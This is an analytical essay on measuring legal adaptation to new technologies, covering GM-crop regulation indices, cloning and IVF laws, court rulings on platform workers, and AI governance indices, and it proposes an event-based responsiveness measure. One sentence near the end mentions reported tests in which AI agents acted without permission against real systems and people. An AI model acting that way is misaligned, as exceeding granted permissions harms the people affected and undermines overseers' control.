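Genetically modified (GM) crops reached the market in 1994 with a slow-ripening tomato, and large-scale planting began in 1996 with a herbicide-tolerant soybean. *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information* (Vigani and Olper, 2012) scores the GM rules of 60 countries, as they stood in June 2008, on six dimensions.

| Dimension | Strictest rule short of a ban | Its score | Score for a GM-free country |
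|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Mandatory, on the precautionary principle | 3 | 4 |
| Risk assessment | Mandatory | 2 | 3 |
| Labelling | Mandatory, with a threshold of 1% or less | 3 | 4 |
| Traceability | Mandatory | 2 | 3 |
| Coexistence | Exhaustive guidelines | 3 | 4 |
| International agreements | Membership of both main agreements | 2 | 2 (if a member of both) |
| Total | | 15 | 20 |

The EU follows the precautionary principle and applies special rules to any product made from GM crops. The American approach exempts products that are essentially equivalent to conventional ones, and scores 2 points for approval. Coexistence rules keep GM crops apart from others, for example by requiring a minimum distance between fields.

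The index adds the six scores without weights and divides by 20. Hong Kong got 1 point for a proposal for risk assessment and 1 point for voluntary labelling, so it scored 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, the lowest in the sample. The United States scored 0.35 and EU members averaged 0.69. Nine of those members, including France and Italy, scored 0.75, the most a country can get without banning GM products. Zambia and Zimbabwe had banned them and scored 1.00.

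Placing a ban at the top of every scale has odd results. A country that requires no risk assessment because it has no rules scores 0, while one that requires none because it admits no GM products scores 3. This makes sense as a measure of how hard it is to sell GM food, but it is much less useful for comparing bans with detailed rules, because it treats a ban as just a stricter set of rules.

The index cannot measure speed either. Britain, Norway, Poland and Spain all scored 0.60 in 2008, and the scores do not show which country reached that level first. Assuming that every country started from zero in 1996 and dividing each score by the 12 years to 2008 would only reproduce the ranking by strictness, with Norway at 0.05 a year, the United States at 0.03 and Zambia at 0.08. It would also make the United States look slow, although American regulators had cleared the genetically modified tomato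 for sale by 1994. A second edition of the index would at least show which countries' scores had changed since 2008.

Vigani and Olper built the index to explain strictness. In a regression on 55 of the countries, scores were higher where food exports to the EU and Japan made up more of a country's trade, where organic farms covered more land and where environmental regulation was stronger. They were lower where GM crops covered more land. Private ownership of newspapers and television went with stricter rules in countries with an income above about $6,600 a head, and with laxer rules in poorer ones. Vigani and Olper attribute this to commercial media selling alarming stories about food to consumers in rich countries, while in poor countries their audience is mostly farmers. That is plausible, but they had data only on who owned the media, not on what the media reported.

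The regression explains 73.5% of the variation in scores, or 59.1% without the media variables. With 13 predictors, regional controls and only 55 countries, some of that fit is probably due to chance. A later version, published in 2013, accounts for similar rules in neighbouring countries and still finds that farming, institutions and the media matter. Neither version can show the order of events, which matters because lenient rules let farmers plant GM crops, and farmers who plant them lobby for lenient rules. Vigani and Olper tested statistically for this problem and did not find it, but dated laws and yearly planting figures would give a more direct answer.

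### Coverage and adaptation in the EU

The EU first legislated on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 1990, before anybody sold a GM crop, and replaced that directive in 2001. After CRISPR arrived in 2012, breeders could change a plant's own genes precisely without adding any from another species, but it was unclear whether the resulting plants were legally GMOs. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they were. The 2001 directive exempted older mutation techniques with a long safety record, and the court refused to extend the exemption to the new techniques.

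The ruling settled whether EU law covered gene-edited plants. Under the court's reading, the law had applied since breeders first made one, so the lag to coverage is zero, or six years if measured until the ruling made this certain. The rules themselves did not change. The plants were subject to GMO rules that had been in place for more than two decades, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*.

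The EU adapted its rules in June 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The regulation creates two categories of plants. Plants with limited changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will follow a simplified path, and officials will treat them like conventional plants once they have verified that the changes qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GMO rules (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the easier category. The regulation provides no new route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

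The reform was adopted 14 years after CRISPR and eight years after the ruling. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the rules will apply two years after entry into force, so no plant will use the new path before 2028. An adoption count would miss the reform, and a strictness index would record a lower score, which a careless reader might mistake for retreat. In Bennett Moses's terms, supporters of the reform thought a clear rule covered too much, and the legislature narrowed it.

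### Does moral alarm speed up bans, and commerce slow down rules?

One possible explanation for these dates is that moral alarm speeds up bans, while commercial use slows detailed rules because the affected businesses and customers fight over them.

| Trigger | Legal response | Kind | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly announced, 1997 | California's temporary ban | Ban | under 1 |
| | Council of Europe protocol opens | Ban | 0.9 |
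| | Japan's cloning law, November 2000 | Ban | 3.8 |
| | Britain's cloning ban, December 2001 | Ban | 4.8 |
| | US federal statute | Ban | none passed |
| Gene-edited babies announced, 2018 | China's new offence takes effect | Ban | 2.3 |
| First IVF birth, 1978 | Victoria's statute | Detailed rules | 6 |
| | Britain's statute | Detailed rules | 12 |
| | France's statute | Detailed rules | 16 |
| | Finland's statute | Detailed rules | 28 |
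| CRISPR, 2012 | EU regulation on gene-edited plants | Detailed rules | 14 |

The bans that passed all came faster than the detailed rules. However, the cloning bans are timed from the birth of a sheep, Dolly, while the IVF rules are timed from the birth of a person, Louise Brown. Using matching triggers makes the contrast stronger. Britain's IVF statute came 31 years after scientists produced the first rabbits by IVF in 1959. If the trigger is instead the first person, every cloning ban is early, because no cloned person exists yet.

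It is less clear whether alarm explains the speed. Alarm was at least as strong in Congress and at the UN as in Michigan, but it led to many bills and drafts and no binding ban. Members of Congress and UN delegates agreed on banning the cloning of babies, but they could not separate that ban from the question of embryo research, on which they disagreed. Alarm may get a ban onto the agenda quickly, but the ban seems to need agreement on its scope to become law.

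The bans were also easier to pass because cloning babies was not a business, and no clinics, patients or investors stood to lose. Alarm and the absence of commerce coincided in these cases, so comparing dates cannot show which of them sped up the bans.

The claim that commerce slows lawmaking has weaker support. IVF fits the claim because thousands of patients were using the treatment while legislators argued, but IVF also raised moral questions that could have caused the delay on their own. In Vigani and Olper's data, countries that grow more GM crops have weaker rules on traceability and coexistence, but this doesn't show how quickly they adopted those rules. The EU wrote its first GMO rules before there was a market.

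European coexistence rules suggest that slow rule-making can also hold back a technology's commercial use. In 2003 the European Commission asked member states to draw up rules for growing GM and conventional crops side by side. Many took years, and in 2010 farmers in only six of the 27 countries grew GM maize, although the EU had approved it. Vigani and Olper point out that farmers could not in practice plant it without such rules, so a government that disliked GM crops could in effect ban them by not finishing the rules.

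Detailed rules can also come quickly. Britain extended its licensing system to cloned embryos for research in early 2001, less than four years after Dolly the sheep was announced and before it had specifically banned reproductive cloning. It could do this by regulation because the 1990 Act had already set up an agency to license embryo research.

These cases support a narrower claim, that legislatures can ban a technology quickly when they agree on what to forbid and nobody depends on it yet. To test the broader claim, a researcher would need to date bans and detailed rules separately for each technology and country, and collect yearly measures of press alarm and sales. The most informative cases would be those where alarm and sales push lawmakers in different directions, such as GM crops in countries where they were both feared and grown.

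## Adaptation by courts, and whether common law systems adapt faster

In 2003 the House of Lords held that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 covered cloned embryos, which applied the law to a new technology without changing the Act's text. Datasets that count statutes miss such rulings. If judges make more law in some countries than in others, these datasets will make those countries look slower to adapt than they are. Some economists and legal scholars argue that judge-made law allows common law countries to adapt faster than civil law countries.

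### How a court changes the law without a new statute

Judges often adapt law by applying a broad phrase to situations its drafters never encountered. British legislation gives the minimum wage and paid holiday to any "worker", a category that includes people who agree to work personally for a business that is not their customer. Parliament enacted that wording in 1996. Uber launched its taxi app in London in 2012 (Fairwork, 2021) and treated its drivers as independent businesses. In February 2021 the Supreme Court held that the drivers were workers, partly because Uber set the fares and controlled how they did the job. *Uber and Beyond* (2021) points out that the judgment applies far beyond the drivers who sued.

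A dataset of platform work statutes would show no British response in 2021. Measures of legal text would also miss the Supreme Court's Uber ruling that year, because the wording of the law had not changed. A dataset of rulings would include it, but the coder would have to choose between several dates. An employment tribunal ruled for the drivers in October 2016, and Uber lost two appeals before the case reached the Supreme Court. The lag from Uber's London launch is four years to the first ruling and nine to the last.

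Civil law courts do the same. Article 1382 of the French civil code of 1804 required anyone whose act injured another person to compensate them. According to *Law and Finance: Why Does Legal Origin Matter?* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2003), French judges built a body of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, on that article. They also reworked the law on gifts and unjust enrichment through their rulings.

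Officials can change the effect of a law without a new statute or court ruling. Dutch tax authorities recently resumed action against companies that wrongly treat their staff as self-employed. *The Classification Conundrum* (2026), by Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, reports early signs that companies are using fewer contractors, possibly even where using them is lawful.

### The adaptability argument

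Beck and colleagues wanted to explain why countries with different legal traditions have different financial systems. One of the explanations they tested is that some traditions adjust better to changing commercial conditions. The usual argument for the common law has these steps:

1. Judges make law in common law countries when they decide cases, while civil law countries rely on legislators.
2. Disputes bring new facts before judges, one case at a time.
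3. People challenge bad rules in court more often than good ones, so repeated litigation replaces bad rules with better ones.
4. Legislators cannot revise statutes quickly enough to achieve the same result.
5. Therefore common law countries adapt sooner.

The French tort cases show that the contrast between judges and legislators is too simple, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. They draw on the legal historians John Dawson and John Henry Merryman, who treat French doctrine as a deviation from a long European tradition of judge-made law. The French revolutionaries distrusted judges, and Robespierre wanted the word "jurisprudence" removed from the language. Under Napoleon's code, judges were supposed to apply the legislature's rules mechanically. Germany never accepted this doctrine. French courts soon worked around it, but France exported it to its colonies without their workarounds.

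This version predicts that many countries that inherited French law will adapt slowly, while common law countries, German-law countries and France itself will adapt well. It gives no reason to expect Britain to respond sooner than Germany.

Litigation can weed out bad rules even if judges are poor at recognising them. Suppose a new technology has made an old rule harmful. An appeal court hears a case about the bad rule in one year out of two on average. People have less reason to sue under a good rule, so the court hears a case in only one year out of ten. Suppose also that judges cannot tell the rules apart and switch from one to the other in a fifth of cases.

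- The yearly chance of leaving the bad rule is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.
- The yearly chance of leaving the good rule is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
- In the long run, the good rule is in force 10 ÷ (10 + 2) = 83% of the time.

That is an impressive result for judges who choose at random. But the bad rule lasts 10 years on average (1 ÷ 0.10), and a legislature that reviewed the subject every five years could replace it sooner. The model is a better argument that case law ends up with good rules than that it reaches them quickly.

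It also assumes that harm determines which cases reach the courts. A company that faces thousands of similar claims can settle those it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win, and the resulting rulings will then tend to favour the company.

*Statute Law or Case Law?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2008) compares the two systems in a formal model. In the model, courts can adjust to circumstances that a statute did not foresee, but because they rule after the event, they are tempted to do what suits the parties in front of them at the expense of good incentives for everyone else. Case law does better than statute where circumstances vary a lot or change often, and worse where they are stable. This supports the adaptability argument for case law when technology changes fast, provided that cases reach the courts promptly.

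### Do common law courts settle on one rule?

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested the claim about litigation using 461 appeal decisions by American state courts between 1970 and 2005. The decisions applied the "economic loss rule" to construction disputes. This rule stops people from suing in tort for a purely financial loss. For example, an owner who has to pay to repair a badly built wall must rely on a contract with the builder.

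The law did not settle over the 35 years, and it developed differently in different states. One might expect the states to have reached similar law if litigation steadily replaced worse rules with better ones.

This is one rule in one industry, and different rules might suit different states. The evidence also concerns the direction of change rather than its speed, so it cannot show that the courts were slow. But these courts share a legal tradition and a language, and they are free to follow one another's reasoning. If they diverge on an ordinary commercial question, knowing that a court belongs to a common law system is a weak basis for predicting what it will do with a new technology.

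### Evidence from financial systems

Beck and colleagues used cross-country regressions to compare the adaptability explanation with a political one, in which some legal traditions favour the state over private owners. They used each country's legal family to predict how adaptable its law was and how far the state controlled its judges. They then tested which of these predicted values accounted for differences in financial development, and found that adaptability did.

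Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine acknowledge that their measures of state control over judges and of the law's adaptability are imperfect. They also acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to separate, since judges under state control are less likely to make law. Their later paper, *Law and Firms' Access to Finance* (2004), used a survey of firms about obstacles to raising money and again found that adaptability mattered more.

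*State History, Legal Adaptability and Financial Development* (2018) reports that German and Scandinavian civil law countries started with less developed financial systems than common law countries, but that their systems improved as their history of statehood lengthened. French civil law countries did not catch up in this way, which fits the argument about Napoleon's code.

All of these studies explain financial outcomes. A country could have a large stock market for many reasons, and the market's size does not show whether the law changed in 1985 or 1995. Testing whether common law systems adapt faster requires data on when laws changed.

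### Legal families year by year

The Cambridge shareholder scores provide such dates. Siems scored 20 countries for every year from 1995 to 2005 on ten protections, including how many shares an investor needs to put an item on a meeting's agenda and how many directors must be independent. The highest possible total was 10.

Japan, France, Canada, Britain and the United States had the five highest totals in both 1995 and 2005. Canada and Pakistan are both common law countries, but in 1995 Canada had one of the three highest totals and Pakistan one of the three lowest. By 2005 the United States and France had the same total, 7.25, from different protections. The lowest total in the sample rose from 1.8 to 3.4, while the highest totals never went much above 7.5.

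To see whether the laws were becoming more alike, Siems compared each country with all the others, one protection at a time, and averaged the differences. The average fell until 2003 and rose slightly in 2004. He traced the rise to two changes. Germany ended the last exceptions to its ban on shares with extra votes, and Britain's Combined Code for listed companies added a recommendation that half of a board be independent. Neither change came from a court, even in Britain, where the common law originated.

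Siems found that common law countries' shareholder laws resembled one another more than those in the French or German families did. He argues that ideas travel easily between common law countries because they share a legal language and much of their history. Canada and Malaysia kept up with British reforms, but Austria also kept up with German law and Luxembourg with French law. Most Latin American countries copied a European company law long ago and then changed it little, which Siems attributes mainly to weak adaptability. Japan copied German law and later American law, and by 1995 it scored higher than either Germany or the United States.

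The Cambridge group's other work supports a limited common law advantage. Armour, Deakin and colleagues (2008) found that common law countries protected shareholders more than civil law countries did between 1995 and 2005, but that civil law countries were catching up. They attribute the gap to a head start, since the emerging international standard was based mainly on British and American practice and common law countries had less to change. They found no evidence that the legal changes affected stock markets in the long run, which weakens the link that Beck and colleagues drew between adaptable law and finance. In the group's data, legal family explains little of the trend in shareholder protection but more of the trend in creditor protection.

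These studies could, however, have missed a faster response by common law countries through case law. Siems left out judge-made law on directors' duties of loyalty and care because the outcomes depend so much on the facts of each case that he could not code them consistently. Common law judges do much of their work in that kind of law. The scores are still good evidence that common law countries did not consistently lead on rules that are easy to code.

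Legal families are also crude categories. English, Dutch and French merchants founded similar colonial companies, and by the end of the nineteenth century the main features of company law were much the same in most countries. India and South Africa have mixed systems, and Britain spent decades implementing EU directives. A regression that groups Britain with Pakistan and France with Argentina gives more weight to each country's early legal history than to anything its lawmakers have done since.

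### The Platform Work Index

Platform work is a better test of adaptation to digital technology, and the Cambridge group's coding of it includes court rulings. The *Centre for Business Research Platform Work Index* (Bishop, Carter and Deakin, 2025) scores 95 countries for each year from 2016 to 2025 on how far platform workers come within the scope of labour and social security law. It mainly measures coverage, and does not record how generous the minimum wage or holiday pay is once a worker qualifies.

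The three lawyers wrote a coding template that scales the differences between countries' laws from 0 to 1. They applied it themselves, following Spamann's advice to code centrally. They worked from statutes and judgments, helped by country reports from Fairwork and the European Training Foundation, an EU agency. One lawyer scored each country, another reviewed the scores, and then all three checked that they had applied the template consistently.

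Cambridge Judge Business School's *Digitalisation and the Future of Work* reports the averages in the table, except for the last row, which is an estimate for the remaining countries. The estimate assumes that the index includes all 38 OECD members.

| Average score | 2016 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| OECD members | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Other countries (estimate) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

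Scores were sharply divided around the worldwide average of 0.27. The school's summary covers 94 countries, one fewer than the dataset's description gives, and 52 of them scored zero at both the start and the end. The other 42 must have averaged about 0.6 in 2025. About a third of all countries scored 0.5 or more, and eleven got the highest score.

More than half the sample is therefore censored, and the median lag is unknown. The series also begins four years after Uber reached London, so it doesn't show when countries that already had a positive score in 2016 responded.

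A score of zero means that no court or legislature had intervened to protect platform workers. A country could score zero because officials have ignored thousands of platform workers, or because platforms have barely arrived there. Distinguishing these cases requires separate figures on the spread of platforms.

The rise in scores for platform work looks like a response to platforms in particular. Scores in the general Cambridge labour index changed relatively little over the same ten years, and a worldwide shift towards protecting workers would probably have raised both indices. Part of the difference may arise because the platform work scores started near zero and had more room to rise.

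### Who moved first, courts or legislatures

According to the business school, courts led the legal response to platform work. Many platforms said their workers were self-employed, but judges in several countries concluded that tracking workers and ranking their performance through the apps gave the platforms enough control to make the workers employees. Some legislatures then gave platform workers certain rights through a category between employee and self-employed, while others presumed that they were employees unless the platform proved otherwise.

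Courts also acted before legislatures in civil law countries. In Spain, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that a rider for the delivery company Glovo was an employee. The Riders' Law extended that status to other food delivery riders in 2021, according to the International Social Security Association's *Platform workers and social security*. Counted from Glovo's founding in Barcelona in 2015, the lag was five years for the ruling and six for the statute.

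The next table lists some of the best-known responses. The years refer to a statute or a ruling by a top court.

| Jurisdiction | Tradition | Response | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Civil | Statute gives platform workers a few rights, such as help with accident insurance | 2016 |
| Italy | Civil | Statute sets minimum protections for delivery riders | 2019 |
| California | Common | Statute adopts a strict test for self-employment | 2019 |
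| Spain | Civil | Supreme Court ruling on Glovo | 2020 |
| Britain | Common | Supreme Court ruling on Uber | 2021 |
| Belgium | Civil | Statute presumes employment if certain criteria are met | 2022 |
| Chile | Civil | Statute protects both employed and independent platform workers | 2022 |
| Mexico | Civil | Statute treats those who earn at least a monthly minimum wage as employees | 2024 |
| Australia | Common | Statute creates an "employee-like" category | 2024 |
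| Malaysia | Common | Statute defines "gig worker" and adds rights | 2025 |
| New Zealand | Common | Supreme Court ruling on Uber | 2025 |

The median year is 2021 for the civil law countries and 2024 for the common law jurisdictions. These are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, and platforms arrived in different places at different times. Lower courts had ruled earlier in some places, as the British tribunal did in 2016. Still, nothing in the list suggests that common law systems went first. Two of the four common law countries outside the United States acted through their legislatures.

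The Platform Work Index could be used to test properly whether common law systems adapt faster. A researcher would find the first year in which each country's score rose, record whether a court or a legislature caused the rise, and compare hazard rates across legal families, controlling for income and the spread of platforms. EU members would have to be treated separately, because the EU's Platform Work Directive required all of them to introduce a presumption of employment by December 2026.

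### Rulings that do not last, and courts that wait

A ruling can be less durable than a statute. In 2018 California's Supreme Court adopted the "ABC" test, which treats a worker as an employee unless the company shows that (A) it does not control the work, (B) the work falls outside its usual business, and (C) the worker runs an independent trade of the same kind. The legislature wrote the test into statute in 2019. Uber, Lyft and other companies then funded Proposition 22, a ballot measure exempting app-based drivers, and voters approved it in November 2020. Although the court and legislature both acted quickly, drivers lost most of what they had gained within about two years. The business school reports that platforms elsewhere have also sued to reverse or get around rulings and lobbied to block or weaken bills.

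Courts in one country can also reach different answers for different platforms. The British Supreme Court ruled for Uber drivers in 2021 but held in 2023 that Deliveroo's riders were not workers, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deliveroo judgment shows how gig economy platforms and courts are eroding workers' rights* reports. The riders' freedom to send a substitute counted heavily against them. Eight months earlier the Dutch Supreme Court had held that Deliveroo's riders in the Netherlands were employees, so in this pair of cases the civil law court gave riders more protection than the common law court did.

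The British Deliveroo judgment counts as a legal response because it settled a question about a new kind of work, but an index of protection would give it no credit because it left the riders without rights. A researcher measuring how soon the law became clear should therefore record rulings against workers as well as rulings for them. The same problem arises with statutes. Greek law, for example, presumes that platform workers are not employees if four conditions are met, although it also gives them some trade union and safety rights.

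Judges also have to wait for somebody to sue, and companies can make that difficult. David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Ontario, began a class action in 2017 to claim the rights of an employee. His contract required him to take any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands and to pay about US$14,500 in upfront fees. The Supreme Court of Canada struck the clause down in June 2020. By then the parties had spent three years disputing whether a Canadian court could hear the case, and no judge had decided whether he was an employee.

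A dataset can avoid some of these difficulties by recording, for each country, the dates of the first ruling by any court, the first ruling by a top court, any reversal, and the first statute, along with whom each one favoured. Britain's entries would be 2016 and 2021 for the rulings in favour of Uber drivers, 2023 for the ruling against Deliveroo riders, and a blank for the statute.

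## Indices of AI governance: what they count, and what responsiveness would require

Several organisations publish comparisons of how governments handle AI. Some count laws, others rate how well prepared a government is or how well it protects rights, and the newest examine individual legal provisions. None of them measures how quickly law adapts to the technology, although readers can easily mistake a rising figure for faster adaptation.

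### Counting laws, and a break in the series

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, has the best-known count of AI-related laws, covering those that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. Fourteen countries passed 96 between them. The figures come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of changes in digital policy. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the method combines automated searches for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" with AI analysis of the texts and manual checks.

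A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used a different method, searching the legislation of 114 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for the single phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. It found 204 laws in 39 countries. Nine countries appear in the published rankings of both editions.

| Country | 2025 edition: laws passed 2016–24 | 2026 edition: laws passed 2016–25 |
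|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

The 2026 edition covers an extra year, so its totals should be at least as high as the earlier edition's, but for five of the nine countries they are lower. Repeals might explain the loss of a few laws, but they are very unlikely to explain the loss of 15 Russian laws. The two editions use methods that differ in what they count as an AI law.

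Joining the two series makes the number of laws appear to fall from 40 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Removing the countries outside the G20 from the older series would not fix this, because the counts differ even for the same countries. The safe choice is to use only the newer series, which applies one method back to 2016 but leaves out about a hundred places.

Stanford HAI mentions the change in a footnote, but people who download the data elsewhere may miss it. The title of Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) differs from that of the 2026 page only in its last year, although the two pages cover different countries and use different search methods. The 2025 edition was not comparable with earlier ones either, because Stanford HAI had dropped countries whose legislative databases were hard to access.

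The count of American state laws seems consistent between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition credits California with 42 laws up to 2024, and the 2026 edition adds 20 for 2025 and gives a total of 62. The figures for New York (8 + 10 = 18) and Texas (5 + 12 = 17) also add up. All the states together passed 131 laws in 2024 and 150 in 2025, so we can reasonably say that their output grew by about 15%.

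Even a consistent count mixes very different laws. The 2025 edition includes a French law that lets the media regulator use AI to detect online piracy and an Austrian law that set up an advice centre on AI. The counts also leave out rules written by agencies. China, which regulates AI largely through its internet regulator, has one law in the newer ranking. The EU has no entry, so the AI Act does not count toward any country's total.

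### Readiness, rights and mixed scores

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, rates how well prepared governments are to use AI for the public's benefit. The 2025 edition combines 69 indicators in six pillars, including policy capacity, AI infrastructure and resilience. According to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, its main lesson is that governance matters more than technology alone.

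This series also has a break, because the method changed after the 2024 edition, which *Data Critique* describes as having 40 indicators in three pillars. Egypt rose from 65th of 188 countries in that edition to 51st of 195 in the next, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, but some of the rise may come from the new method. Egypt, Australia, Britain and Serbia all scored 100 for policy capacity. Britain has no general AI statute and relies on its existing regulators, so a government can evidently get full marks for policy without such a statute.

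*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on whether their governments protect people from harm by AI, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The average score was about 35 out of 100. Although 126 governments had made some commitment, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy framework was active, and in 45% in the Global South. Only 39 governments protect workers, and fewer than one in five require disclosure of the algorithms the state uses.

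*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) scores countries on seventeen indicators of AI policy, five of civil society involvement, and fifteen of general conditions such as the rule of law. A final indicator lowers the score of governments that use AI systems with unacceptable risks. The general conditions include the affordability of devices and the share of low-carbon energy, so a country's score can rise because devices became more affordable.

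About two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the index's two editions came from the EU AI Act. The gain is much less widespread than it looks, because one decision in Brussels changed the law in every member state, as happened with the EU's directive on electronic signatures.

The AGILE Index groups 43 indicators into four pillars, which cover a country's level of AI development, its environment for governing AI, its governance instruments, and their effectiveness. The first edition, published in February 2024, covered 14 countries. A country could raise its total score by expanding its AI industry without changing its law.

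### Scoring the provisions themselves

A government's best-known AI law may be a small part of what it has done about AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes scoring every official instrument that a government has adopted by a stated cutoff date, including strategies and guidance. Evaluators score each item from 1, when a defined search finds no provision, to 5, when the rules are detailed and complete, or mark it "not scorable" if the search is inconclusive.

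The framework's 25 criteria separate legal force from detail. On legal force, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would score 5, and Singapore's voluntary framework would score 2, even though it may describe good practice more clearly than a statute does. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any whole country, so there is no ranking to test.

One criterion, adaptability to technological advances, gives credit for monitoring the technology and having a defined process for updating the rules. That could be a useful predictor, but a government could score well before adapting any rules. The cutoff date is more promising for measuring speed. Each reassessment creates a new version with its own list of instruments, so repeated scoring would produce a dated record.

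Schwab and colleagues' mapping of general-purpose AI rules is narrower and already has results. It covers four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of these provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. South Africa had no provisions in any area after its government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

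| Measure | Coverage | What it records | What can raise a country's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2026 | G20 countries | Number of AI-related laws | Any new law that deals with AI |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 195 governments | 69 indicators of preparedness | New policy, better infrastructure, more use of AI by the state |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | 135 countries | 38 indicators of policy and practice | New rules, evidence of implementation, better general conditions |
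| AGILE Index 2025 | 40 countries | 43 indicators of AI development and governance | A stronger AI sector or stronger governance |
| Evaluation framework 2026 | 8 jurisdictions | 25 criteria for policy documents | Rules that are clearer, broader or more binding |
| Mapping of general-purpose AI rules 2026 | 20 jurisdictions | 101 instruments, coded by provision | More provisions in four areas (it gives no overall score) |

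### Volume, strictness, readiness and responsiveness

Responsiveness is how much and how soon law changes for a given change in the technology or its risks. In its simplest form it is a ratio:

responsiveness = change in law ÷ change in technology

Responsiveness is the change in law divided by the change in use of the technology, and existing indices measure at best the change in law. Suppose that two countries each raise their strictness score for chatbots by 0.2 over the same two years, while the share of adults who use chatbots rises from 5% to 15% in the first country and from 5% to 45% in the second. The score rises by 0.02 for each extra percentage point of use in the first country and by 0.005 in the second. An index of strictness would show equal changes, although the first country was four times as responsive.

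The number of AI laws is an even weaker measure of responsiveness. A legislature that passes ten laws about AI research funding has a high count but may have done nothing about a new risk. A country can score high on strictness because of a law that is older than the technology. Readiness measures whether a government could act, so Britain's full marks for policy capacity don't show whether or when it has acted on any particular problem.

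Neither half of the ratio has an agreed unit. The number of users is a poor measure of risk, since a model can become able to help criminals write malware without gaining any users. Benchmark scores measure capability better, but a ten-point rise on one test is not equivalent to a ten-point rise on another. Counting responses to particular events avoids the need for a common unit.

### A measure based on events

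A researcher could build such a measure in five steps:

1. Choose dated events, such as the release of a new capability or a documented harm, by a rule fixed in advance.
2. For each event, list the legal responses that would address it, before checking which governments have adopted them.
3. For each jurisdiction, check whether existing law already did what the response requires.
4. If it did not, record the date on which a binding response began to apply.
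5. Calculate the share of listed responses that applied within 12 months of the event, and within 24.

For jurisdiction *j* and a window of *m* months,

share(j, m) = responses that applied within *m* months ÷ responses on the list

The researcher should include an event only after its whole window has passed. For example, Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two AI developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The share of those incidents that any government responds to within 12 months will not be final until July 2027.

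### Two events and three jurisdictions

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can serve as the capability event, and the spread of AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift on the social network X in late January 2024 can serve as the harm event. The table lists two responses to each event, with the date each response began to apply and the lag to the nearest month.

| Response | EU | United States (federal) | China |
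|---|---|---|---|
| **After ChatGPT** | | | |
| Developers must disclose what data they trained on, to the public or a regulator | 2 August 2025 (32 months) | None | 15 August 2023 (9 months) |
| AI-generated content must carry a label or mark | 2 December 2026 for existing systems (48 months) | None | Rule already issued |
| **After the Swift images** | | | |
| Publishing such images is a crime | Due by June 2027 (41 months) | 19 May 2025 (16 months) | Older law covers it |
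| Platforms must remove such images after a complaint | Older law covers it | 19 May 2026 (28 months) | Older law covers it |

Both American dates come from the Take It Down Act, which the president signed on 19 May 2025. The criminal ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for a duty to remove reported images within 48 hours. The EU's criminal provision is in a directive on violence against women, adopted in May 2024. That was less than four months after the images spread, but the Commission had proposed the directive in 2022. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

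Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act had required the largest platforms to act on complaints about illegal content. China's obscenity law covered the images there, as did its 2021 Civil Code, which forbids using technology to fake a person's likeness.

The results depend heavily on how existing law counts.

| Jurisdiction | Within 12 months, existing law counts as a response | Within 24 months, existing law counts as a response | Within 12 months, existing law left out | Within 24 months, existing law left out |
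|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| United States (federal) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| China | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

China has the highest share of responses within two years, although it has only one law in the AI Index. The United States has the most laws, and its share is one in four. The EU has the most comprehensive AI statute of the three but no new response on the list within two years.

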